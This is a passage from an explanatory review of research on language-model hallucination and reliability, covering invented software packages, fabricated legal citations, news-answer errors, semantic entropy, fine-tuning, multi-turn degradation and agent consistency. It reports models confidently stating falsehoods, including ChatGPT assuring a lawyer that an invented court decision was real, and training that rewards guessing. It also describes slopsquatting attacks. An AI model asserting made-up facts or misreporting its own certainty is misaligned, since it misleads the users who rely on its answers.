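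Fan and colleagues also asked models 350 short questions, some about real but obscure papers and artworks and others about invented ones. Models were more likely to decline to answer when the paper or artwork did not exist. The researchers suspect that an obscure paper leaves some traces in the training data, enough for a model to guess but too few for it to guess correctly. If so, tests built on invented names make models look more cautious than they are with real, little-known subjects.

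All the models in HalluHard date from 2025. Newer and larger models did better. Without search, hallucination rates averaged 85.1 percent for GPT-5-nano, 71.8 percent for GPT-5 and 58.8 percent for GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning. Scores on AA-Omniscience have risen considerably since then, so the best models of late 2026 would probably do better still on HalluHard.

### Invented software packages

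Programmers often install packages of ready-made code from public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. This is one of the few kinds of falsehood that a computer can count on a large scale, because it can look up each name in the registry.

Invented software package names are also a security risk. Anyone can register an unused name, so an attacker can find out which names models tend to invent and upload malicious code under them. A programmer who follows the model's advice then installs the malicious code. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

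In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) repeated a study that Spracklen and colleagues had run on models from 2023 and 2024. In April 2026 he gave the same prompts, almost 40,000 in all, to five newer models. That November he checked every suggested package name against the live registries twice, using two methods. He also accounted for when each package first appeared, so a name registered after a model invented it still counted as invented.

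For each of the five models, between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of the packages it mentioned did not exist. In the earlier study, the average was 5.2 percent for commercial models and 21.7 percent for open-source ones. DeepSeek V3.2, the only one of the five with freely available weights, was at 4.8 percent, so the large gap between commercial and open-source models has closed, at least for this model.

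The best of the five newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a rate of 3.63 percent, no improvement on the 3.59 percent of the best model of 2024, GPT-4 Turbo. This is some evidence against the view that every kind of error is shrinking. But Churilov did not test the strongest models of 2026. Haiku and GPT-5.4-mini are small, cheap models, and he ran GPT-5.4-mini with as little reasoning as possible to save money. None of the five could look up a package before recommending it, as a programming agent can.

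The ranking again depends on whether one measures the share of packages that are invented or the share of replies that contain an invented name. GPT-5.4-mini ranked worst on the first measure, with 5.0 percent of the packages it mentioned invented. It ranked best on the second, at 2.2 percent, because it declined or returned no usable code for almost a third of the prompts.

Deciding what counts as false was difficult even in this mechanical test. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave rates of 4.6 to 6.1 percent, which were too high because he had counted some correct code as wrong. A package can have one name for installation and another for use in code. Programmers install the image library Pillow, for example, but refer to it in code as PIL. Correcting this and a few other mistakes lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

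The five models had 104 invented package names in common, so an attacker who registered one of these could reach users of several companies' products. This seems rare so far. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 had been registered about six months later, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and some people register such names to protect users. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

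Software can check in a fraction of a second whether a package exists, which would catch nearly all of these errors. The check would miss the dangerous ones, where an attacker has already registered a package under the made-up name.

### Legal research tools

Law was an early test of whether retrieval could stop hallucinations. By 2024, the legal publishers LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters were selling research assistants that searched the publishers' databases before answering, and some of the marketing promised citations free of hallucinations. That year, Magesh and colleagues at Stanford asked the tools more than 200 legal questions and reported in *Hallucination-Free?* that the tools hallucinated between 17 and 33 percent of the time. GPT-4, without access to the databases, hallucinated in 43 percent of its answers.

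An answer counted as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a real source that did not support it. This matters because the vendor of a tool that links only to decisions in its own database can honestly promise that every linked decision exists, but that promise does not cover what the tool writes about those decisions.

These results are now dated, since the publishers have had more than two years to change their products and the underlying models. Fan and colleagues took most of the legal questions in HalluHard from the Stanford study. With web search, Opus 4.5 failed on 33.0 percent of the claims in its legal answers and GPT-5.2 on 35.6 percent. These rates don't show that nothing has improved since 2024, because HalluHard counts claims rather than answers, uses longer conversations and has stricter requirements for sources than the Stanford study.

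### Questions about the news

Tests made of difficult questions are a poor guide to how often models state falsehoods in ordinary use. The largest study of their answers about news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published in October 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about current events.

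The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. This figure also counts missing context and opinions presented as fact, although newspapers often quoted it as an error rate. Serious sourcing problems, such as a missing or misleading attribution, affected 31 percent of the answers. Major accuracy problems affected 20 percent, the figure closest to a rate of false statements. Some of those answers were wrong only because they were out of date.

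Gemini had significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, far more than the other three, mainly because of its sourcing. It would have stood out much less if the ranking had considered only accuracy.

The BBC ran a similar test on its own in late 2024 and found significant problems in 51 percent of the answers. The figure fell to 37 percent in its part of the 2025 study, though the models involved are now well over a year old. Broadcasters have an interest in the result, because people who get their news from an assistant may stop visiting broadcasters' sites. But journalists are also well placed to notice when an assistant misquotes their reporting.

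### Court filings with invented citations

The best-known invented citations come from *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case in which a passenger sued an airline over a knee injury. In 2023 his lawyers submitted a brief that relied on several court decisions ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a decision was real, and it replied that it was. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

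Many similar cases followed. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court dealt with invented material of this kind. By early November 2025 it listed about 500 cases from several countries, some involving lawyers and others involving people who represented themselves. The material includes invented decisions, false quotations, and real decisions that do not support the argument they were cited for.

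The database shows that invented citations have reached many courts, but not how often models produce them. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many filings people prepared with a language model's help, and nobody keeps that number. The database is also cumulative, so it grows even if invented citations become rarer.

The database also doesn't contain every invented citation. It includes one only if somebody notices it and the court mentions it in a decision. Judges and opposing lawyers now know what to look for, so they probably catch a larger share than in 2023. Many invented citations never reach a court because careful lawyers remove them first. The count therefore depends on how carefully lawyers check citations as well as on how often models invent them.

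Suppose that in one year people use language models for 100,000 filings, and 1 percent of these, or 1,000, contain an invented citation. If the next year they use better models for a million filings and only 0.2 percent contain one, that is 2,000 filings. The number of filings with an invented citation has doubled, although each filing is five times less likely to contain one.

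## Whether models can tell what they do not know

A penalty for wrong answers works only if a model can estimate which of its answers are likely to be wrong. If ChatGPT is indifferent to the truth, as Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue, it seems unlikely to be able to do this.

Test scores suggest that some models can tell what they do not know. On Artificial Analysis's knowledge test, Gemini 4 Carbon declined many questions but was right on about 92 percent of those it answered fully. If it had declined questions at random, it could have scored about 92 percent by answering everything. No model has scored above 68 percent, so Gemini must decline mainly the questions it would otherwise get wrong. The score doesn't show how it does this.

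### Familiar names in Claude

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for such a signal inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. Because a single unit in a network usually takes part in many unrelated computations, they trained a substitute network to imitate part of Claude using 30 million simpler components, called features. Many features respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. The researchers traced how features strengthen or suppress one another as the model produces an answer, then checked the result by turning features up or down in Claude itself.

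One question researchers asked Claude was which sport Michael Batkin plays. Claude did not recognise the name. When they gave it only the start of a sentence, as one would with a base model, Claude continued it with "pickleball". When they asked it the question as an assistant, it apologised and said it had no definite record of him.

The format of a conversation activates a group of "can't answer" features whatever the question is, so Claude declines by default. A name also activates "unknown name" features, which make declining more likely. But a familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" and "known answer" features that suppress both groups, and Claude answers "Basketball". When the researchers turned up the "known answer" features for Batkin, an unfamiliar name, Claude named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they turned those features down for Jordan,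 it sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified".

This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the model lacks the facts. Claude declined to name a paper by Joshua Batson, one of the researchers on the study, but when asked for one by Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the "known answer" features, which held back the tendency to decline. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, Claude declined to name a paper by Karpathy too.

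The signal therefore seems to depend more on whether Claude recognises the name than on whether it has learned the fact. This could also explain why Fan and colleagues found that models decline to answer more often when a paper is invented than when it is real but obscure.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are the successes. They also had to change the features much more than a normal prompt does, and turning up the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. But Ferrando and colleagues had already found features for known and unknown names with a related method, so more than one study supports the basic finding.

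### Semantic entropy

Another way to detect ignorance is to ask the same question several times. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, which is a good sign that it did not know. But answers with different wording can mean the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) proposed a method that compares the meanings of answers instead of their wording. They tested it mostly on models that are now several generations old, such as Llama 2.

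The procedure has three steps.

1. Sample ten answers to the same question at a temperature of 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which another language model judges.
3. Compute the entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are: −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in each group.

One of their examples is the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. The right answer is a mutated protein called KRAS G12C, but a model sometimes answered G12D instead. Suppose that six of ten answers name G12C in various wordings, three name G12D and one names G12V. The entropy is

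0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30 ≈ 0.90

If all ten answers meant the same thing, it would be 0, and if all ten differed, it would be about 2.30. A developer could choose a cut-off, say 0.5, and have the software decline or run a search whenever the entropy is higher. (This is the simple version of the method. The full version also uses the probabilities of the tokens.)

In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, when one question that a model answered correctly and one that it answered wrongly were picked at random, the wrong answer had the higher semantic entropy about 79 percent of the time, averaged over six models and five sets of questions. Guessing would achieve 50 percent, and entropy computed from the exact wording achieved 69 percent. So several answers to the same question contain information about a model's errors that is missing from a single confident answer.

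The method also raises false alarms. When some answers gave the launch date of a television service as 1998 and others as 1 October 1998, the method put them in different groups, because the year does not imply the day.

More seriously, the method misses errors that a model repeats consistently. If a model has learned a common misconception, it may state it ten times out of ten, which gives an entropy of 0. If it recommends walking to the car wash nine times and driving once, the entropy is about 0.33, well below that of the sotorasib example, where the most common answer was right. Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations, and accept that the method does not help with systematic ones.

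In 2026, Hu and colleagues tested semantic entropy on their questions about pairs of similar scientists, using a small Llama 3.1 model. It gave a wrong answer a higher uncertainty score than a right one 53 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. Methods that used the model's internal activity did slightly better, at 57 to 66 percent. A program that compared the answer with both scientists' full profiles reached 99 percent, but the profiles gave it the facts it needed.

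### Training on new facts

Post-training can teach a model to decline to answer, but it may also teach the model to guess. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, such as questions with their answers. If an example contains a fact the model has not learned, fine-tuning trains the model to make a statement that nothing in its weights supports. Several researchers suspected that this would teach models to make things up.

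Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on PaLM 2-S, an older Google model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They sampled 170 answers to each question and classed a fact as unknown if none was right. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets with different shares of unknown facts.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to repeat known ones. If training stopped after five to ten passes through the examples, the unknown facts did little harm. After 50 passes the model had learned them all, and its accuracy on other questions fell. A version trained only on unknown facts went from 96 to 56 percent on questions that the original model had reliably answered correctly. Across all the versions, test accuracy in percent was roughly

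36.9 + 7.3 × *k* − 8.3 × *u*

where *k* and *u* are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, as shares of the training set. If half the examples are unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6, and one that has learned everything about 36.4.

Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to the unknown half of the training questions with "I don't know". With early stopping, the model then answered 59 percent of the test questions and got 62 percent of those right, whereas without the change it answered all of them and got 43 percent right. Right answers therefore fell from 43 to about 36 percent of all questions, while wrong answers fell from 57 to about 22 percent. The test questions were not in the training set, so the model could not have memorised which ones to decline. It must have had some usable information about what it did not know,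 although it also declined some questions it would have got right.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reports the same loss in small Qwen and Llama models. The smallest model's accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93 percent, then fell to 78 percent as the model learned new facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96 percent.

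They then checked whether the model had learned to guess. If it had, it should not matter which names the new facts were about, but it did. After learning that the invented city of Bergadena is in Greece, and other facts like it, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Similar facts about random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb42", did almost no damage, even when there were a million of them. New facts therefore seem to overwrite stored facts about similar things.

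This weakens the idea that fine-tuning teaches models to ignore their own uncertainty, at least in this kind of experiment. The model may be losing knowledge instead. Neither study measured whether the model became less certain about the facts it had lost, which would be the more direct test.

Kaplan and colleagues reduced the drop from 15 points to about 2 with self-distillation. They kept a copy of the model from before it learned the new facts and added a penalty to the training loss whenever the new model's probabilities moved away from the copy's. The model still learned almost as many new facts.

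### Reinforcement learning and unanswerable questions

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning made models less likely to decline questions that have no answer, such as how far a train travels in two hours when no speed is given. The paper attributes this to training that rewards definite answers, while refusals are rare in the training data or earn no reward. Adding artificial maths problems that cannot be solved, for which declining is the right response, offset much of the harm.

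This supports the argument that training rewards guessing, and does so more directly than leaderboard scores do, because the researchers changed the training and abstention changed with it. It also suggests that the models could learn to recognise missing information when training rewarded it. But a model that declines maths problems with a missing speed may still invent a stranger's birthday, because nothing in the text of that question shows that information is missing.

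### What models see, remember and predict

In *HalluWorld*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) tested models in three settings where a program can work out the right answer. One is a set of rooms with doors, fires and floods. Another uses chess positions, and the third uses long records of commands typed on a Linux computer. Some questions ask what is in the current view, and others ask about earlier events or the result of an action. For a further group, the right answer is "cannot determine". Chess has no questions of this kind because the answer can always be worked out from the board.

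The table gives the percentage of wrong answers for two models using extended reasoning.

| | Rooms: GPT-5.5 | Rooms: Opus 4.6 | Chess: GPT-5.5 | Chess: Opus 4.6 | Linux: GPT-5.5 | Linux: Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current view | 0.4 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 22.7 | 0.9 | 9.5 |
| Memory | 5.9 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 10.2 |
| Results of actions | 25.3 | 25.2 | 1.0 | 48.0 | 0.9 | 10.4 |
| Cannot determine | 0.1 | 3.4 | – | – | 23.1 | 39.4 |

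GPT-5.5 described what was in front of it almost perfectly. Opus 4.6 did worse in chess, but the chess questions about the current view include whether a piece is defended, which takes more than reading the board. Both models had trouble predicting what would happen in the rooms.

Memory depended heavily on extended reasoning. GPT-5.5 got 85 percent of the chess memory questions wrong without it and none wrong with it. But in the rooms, extended reasoning raised Opus 4.6's error rate on the results of actions from 20 to 25 percent.

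The models were good at recognising missing evidence in the rooms and bad at it in the Linux records. One possible reason is that a room nobody has entered is obviously missing, whereas a model reading a record of up to 60,000 characters has to check that nothing in it settles the question. More reasoning did not reliably help, since GPT-5.5 did worse on these questions at three of its four reasoning settings than with no reasoning. But there were only about a hundred such questions, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Liu and colleagues also kept only Linux questions that the model writing them had rated as difficult, so programmers should not expect a 23 percent error rate in ordinary work.

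### Facts that models have but do not use

A signal that a model lacks knowledge is little help if the model has the relevant facts and still answers wrongly. Hu and colleagues found many such cases when they compared their scientist questions with separate questions about the same facts. With little reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered both separate questions correctly for 76 percent of the pairs, but chose the wrong scientist in 19 percent of those cases. Depending on the model and its settings, 36 to 80 percent of all errors occurred where both separate answers were right, and at most 5.5 percent where both were wrong. Some of the right answers may have been lucky guesses, but probably too few to explain these results.

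The models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous scientist, so they were not simply choosing the more famous one. Hu and colleagues suspect that more specific associations, such as between a person and an award, caused the errors, but they could not examine the models' training data or internal activity to confirm this.

Many of these errors could be corrected. Extended reasoning cut Claude's error rate from 24 to 6 percent, though it slightly raised Gemini's. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, six of the eight configurations made no errors, and the worst got 3.4 percent wrong. The models could therefore compare the two scientists when given the facts, but they often failed to recall the right fact when they needed it.

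### Why this is not yet a world model

These results suggest that a model has some internal information that distinguishes knowledge from guesswork. Claude's features and the spread of repeated answers both reflect some of this information, and a model can learn to act on it. But the information is about familiarity or consistency, and a model can still make false statements about a familiar name or give the same wrong answer repeatedly.

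Marcus's world model would have to store facts, such as which room a key is in. High semantic entropy might show that a model is unsure of the key's location, but it does not provide that location. A system could decline every question about keys without recording where any of them are.

Some evidence suggests that a model's internal features partly record how it reached an answer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active before it answered "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California, Claude answered "Sacramento", California's capital. This shows that Claude had used a fact that was not in the prompt, that Dallas is in Texas. They also found that Claude used a more direct association between Dallas and Austin alongside this step.

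Keeping such a record up to date is harder. In one *HalluWorld* level, a river carries objects along, and a notice board lists where they used to be. Models tended to repeat the old positions instead of working out the new ones from the number of steps that had passed. A better signal that they lacked the answer might have made them decline to respond, but it would not have supplied the new positions.

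## Whether a model that succeeds once will succeed again

A model that completes 90 percent of its tasks might fail the same 10 percent every time, and users can then learn which tasks not to give it. Or it might have a 90 percent chance of completing each task, in which case it can fail today at something it completed yesterday. The average score is the same in both cases, so a tester has to give the model the same task several times to tell them apart.

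### Success in every try

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, did this with customer service. One language model acts as an agent for an online shop or an airline, another plays the customer, and a program checks whether the company's database ends up as it should. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money.

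Their measure of reliability, pass^k, is the chance that a model succeeds in all of *k* tries at a task, averaged over the tasks. If a model succeeds in *c* of *n* tries at one task, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* tries out of *n*. With eight successes in ten tries, there are 45 possible pairs of tries, and both succeeded in 28 of them, so pass^2 is 28/45, or 62 percent.

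If a model has a 90 percent chance of completing every task and its tries are independent, its chance of eight successes in a row (pass^8) is 0.9^8, or about 43 percent. If it always completes nine tasks in ten and never completes the tenth, its pass^8 is 90 percent. A model with an average success rate of 90 percent can therefore have a pass^8 anywhere from about 43 to 90 percent.

GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, completed about 61 percent of the shop tasks on one try and about 25 percent on all eight tries. If it had had the same 61 percent chance of completing every task, it would have completed only 2 percent on all eight. So it could do some tasks reliably, but its success on many others was partly luck.

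Some developers instead report pass@k, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries. This is sensible when a program can easily identify a correct answer, as Lean does with proofs. But it is a poor measure for an agent that issues refunds, because the agent also pays out money in its failed tries.

These two measures can rank current models very differently. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), models tried each of 507 business tasks twenty times. Kimi K3 completed 94 percent of the tasks at least once, more than any other model, but its pass^20 was only 18 percent. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.5 percent. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on average success, at 58 percent, but second on pass^20, at 47 percent.

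GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from late 2025, averaged 46 percent and had a pass^20 of about 12 percent. Of the 507 tasks, it failed 77 every time, completed 44 every time, and completed the other 386, or about three in four, on only some tries. Its pass^20 is higher than 44 out of 507 because the formula used here gives partial credit for, say, nineteen successes in twenty. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra, reliability on these tasks improved much more than average success, which rose by about a quarter while pass^20 roughly quadrupled.

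Programming agents were still inconsistent in the spring of 2026. *SWE Atlas* (2026) gave each agent three tries at each task. Of the tasks an agent completed at least once, it completed a third to a half in all three tries.

### Why identical requests get different answers

Much of this variation comes from sampling, but answers can differ even at a temperature of zero, when the software always takes the most likely token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025, traces the remaining differences to rounding.

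Computers store such numbers with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 again gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

A company's servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the servers are. For speed, the software adds numbers in a different order for batches of different sizes. The same request can therefore produce slightly different probabilities at different times. If two tokens are almost equally likely, the difference can change which one is more likely, and so change the rest of the answer.

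Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The responses diverged further after that.

The company then rewrote the software to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the fixed order raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds. Companies therefore accept most of this inconsistency in exchange for speed, and could remove it without a new kind of network. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that answers also vary with the number and version of the graphics chips, particularly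 in reasoning models, where a tiny early difference can grow into a different line of reasoning.

Identical answers can still be wrong, however. A model that invents a birthday would now invent the same one every time. The user would lose a useful warning, because methods such as semantic entropy detect guesses by how much the answers vary. Repeatability also does not help a user who rewords a request or adds a detail in a second message.

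### Instructions spread over several messages

People often explain what they want bit by bit. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects models. They divided each of 600 complete instructions into parts. The instructions covered six kinds of task, such as writing code, querying a database or solving school mathematics problems.

In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long it will take him to have 60. (The expected answer is five hours, because he gains 12 an hour.) In the divided version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then adds the rate, the target and the melting in later messages, one at a time. A small language model played the user and chose which part to reveal next.

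The fifteen models scored on average 39 percent lower when the instructions came in parts. They kept 95 percent of their original score when they received all the parts at once as a list, so dividing the text was not itself the problem.

Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times to separate ability from reliability. They measured ability as a model's 90th-percentile score and unreliability as the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. Ability fell by 16 percent, while unreliability rose by 112 percent. With the same instruction, a model's good runs scored about 50 points higher than its bad ones.

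The models tended to answer too early. They filled in missing details with assumptions instead of asking for them, then relied on their first answer even after the user had supplied the real details. The two reasoning models in the test, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest. They wrote longer replies, which gave them more room for assumptions.

Setting the temperature to zero cut the gap between GPT-4o's better and worse runs from 18 points to 3 when the instruction was complete, but a gap of about 30 points remained when the instruction came in parts. Repeating what the user had said helped somewhat more. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 93 percent with complete instructions and 59 percent with divided ones. The score with divided instructions rose to 65 percent when each message repeated everything the user had said so far, and to 77 percent when a final message restated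 it all. The practical advice for users is to start a new conversation with one complete request.

The test was artificial, since few users reveal exactly one fact per message. But it was also lenient, because the simulated user never changed the subject and always supplied all the information in the end. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures are weak evidence about current products.

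Later work disputes the cause. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that the models misread what the user wants rather than lack ability. *Found in Conversation* (2026) shows that training can correct much of the problem. It trained models to wait for enough information before answering, using as examples the answers the same models gave when instructions were complete. A small Llama model's score on divided instructions rose from 45 to 72 percent. The test had only about 100 instructions per task, but the size of the gain suggests that this kind of unreliability comes more from post-training than from the models' design.

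Newer models still do somewhat worse later in a conversation. In *ToolTurns* (2026), which tests agents on a series of related requests, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7 percent on opening requests and 68.6 percent on second follow-ups. Across the models, the difference was between 2 and 16 points. The grading may explain some of this difference. The model that judged the answers did not receive the evidence an agent had gathered for earlier requests, so a correct answer that reused this evidence could look unsupported.

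### Errors over many steps

A long task gives a model many chances to go wrong. Yann LeCun used this point in a 2023 debate to argue that models which write one token at a time cannot succeed, and titled one of his slides "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". If the chance of an error at each step is *e*, the chance of getting through *n* steps without one is

(1 − *e*)^*n*

If a model has a 1 percent chance of error at each step, and the errors are independent, it completes 100 steps without an error about 37 percent of the time (0.99^100). For 1,000 steps, the chance is about 1 in 23,000.

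Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that the formula assumes every step has the same chance of error, whatever happened before, and that the model never corrects a mistake. If the model in the example corrects nine out of ten of its errors, only 0.1 percent of its steps leave an uncorrected error, and its chance of success over 100 steps rises from 37 to 90 percent.

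The formula can also serve as an argument for optimism. If *p* is the accuracy of each step, the number of steps a model can complete with a success rate of *s* is

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

The table gives approximate values.

| Accuracy per step | Success over 100 steps | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

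Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99 to 99.9 percent makes the tasks it can finish ten times longer, though the gain looks trivial on a test of single steps. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that tests with short questions can make progress seem to slow down while the length of the tasks models can finish is still growing exponentially.

In practice, steps are not independent, because failures cluster in certain tasks. In *EvoGenUI-Bench* (2026), models build a user interface and then revise it, over five requests in all. Claude Opus 4.7 satisfied 74.9 percent of the requests. If its failures had been independent, it would have satisfied all five in 23.4 percent of the tasks, but it did so in 37.3 percent. GPT-5.5 did so in 21.3 percent, compared with an expected 8.7, and the other six models also exceeded their estimates. LeCun's formula is therefore too pessimistic for a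 given average error rate. Even so, the best of these models failed at least one request in nearly two thirds of the tasks.

### Errors that breed more errors

Differences in task difficulty explain part of this clustering. Sinha and colleagues found that a mistake can also make later mistakes more likely.

They designed a task so simple that poor planning or missing knowledge could not explain the errors. The prompt contains a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. At a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn, its chance would have dropped to about 50 percent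 only after 69 turns, so its accuracy must have fallen along the way.

To test whether the length of the conversation was the reason, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were still almost perfect, so length was not much of a problem for them. But they made more errors when their history contained more, and larger models were no less prone to this.

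This is expected from pretraining, since a text full of wrong sums probably continues with more wrong sums. In HalluHard, some incorrect references also reappeared later in the conversation.

Qwen3 models that reason before they answer did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce the right result instead of the most likely continuation. Or the software may have helped by removing the earlier reasoning from the prompt, so that it could not influence later turns. Deleting the history also helped models that do not reason first, which supports the second explanation but does not rule out the first.

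The researchers also tested how many additions a model could do in a single reply and still get the total right at least 80 percent of the time. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, managed no more than a few. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, managed more than 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By the formula above, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps.

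That is strong evidence against LeCun's conclusion, because GPT-5 also writes one token at a time. The models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But the task has only one kind of step, and a few lines of ordinary code would add the numbers perfectly. Sinha and colleagues say success on it is necessary for long real tasks, but not sufficient. They present their work partly as an answer to the claim that models cannot reason because they fail at puzzles that need many moves.

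### The gap between 50 and 80 percent

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes skilled people. It gives a model tasks of different lengths, mostly in software, and fits a curve to the model's success rate. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed 50 percent of the time, and its 80 percent horizon is the length at which the predicted rate is 80 percent.

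In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's Kwa, West and colleagues estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes, meaning that it succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person that long. Its 80 percent horizon was 15 minutes. Late in 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes. News reports usually quote the 50 percent figure. Someone who wanted Opus 4.5 to succeed four times in five could have given it only tasks that take a person about half an hour.

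If every minute of work carried the same risk of failure, each model's 50 percent horizon would be about 3.1 times its 80 percent horizon (ln 0.5 / ln 0.8). The actual ratio was about 4 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and nearly 11 for Opus 4.5, so length is only part of what makes a task hard for a model. Opus 4.5 did well on some long tasks and failed at some short ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a much shorter 50 percent horizon than Opus 4.5, at 2 hours 42 minutes, but a slightly longer 80 percent horizon, at 32 minutes. The better choice between the two therefore depended on how much failure a user could tolerate.

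The 50 percent horizon has continued to rise. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that are long enough. Even 80 percent is a low standard for many uses, such as bookkeeping, where it would mean getting one month's accounts in five wrong.

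### The Princeton study

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The Princeton researchers divide reliability into four parts, which they measure with twelve scores.

- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task.
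- Robustness is whether it still succeeds when someone rewords the request, a tool fails or data arrive in a different format.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its success.
- Safety is how often it breaks a rule, and how much harm that does.

The researchers tested fifteen models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents did 165 general tasks from the GAIA test, such as finding information on the web and working with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. Each agent did every task five times, at a temperature of zero where possible. The researchers also reworded each request in five ways and made a fifth of the tool calls fail.

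Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Most agents coped well with failed tools and changed formats, but some still had trouble when a request was reworded, such as from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". The agents' stated confidence came to match their average success much better, especially in Claude models, but on GAIA they got no better at identifying which tasks they had failed. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

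Part of this slow progress comes from how the study defines consistency. If *p* is the share of tries at a task that succeed, the score for consistent outcomes is

(2*p* − 1)²

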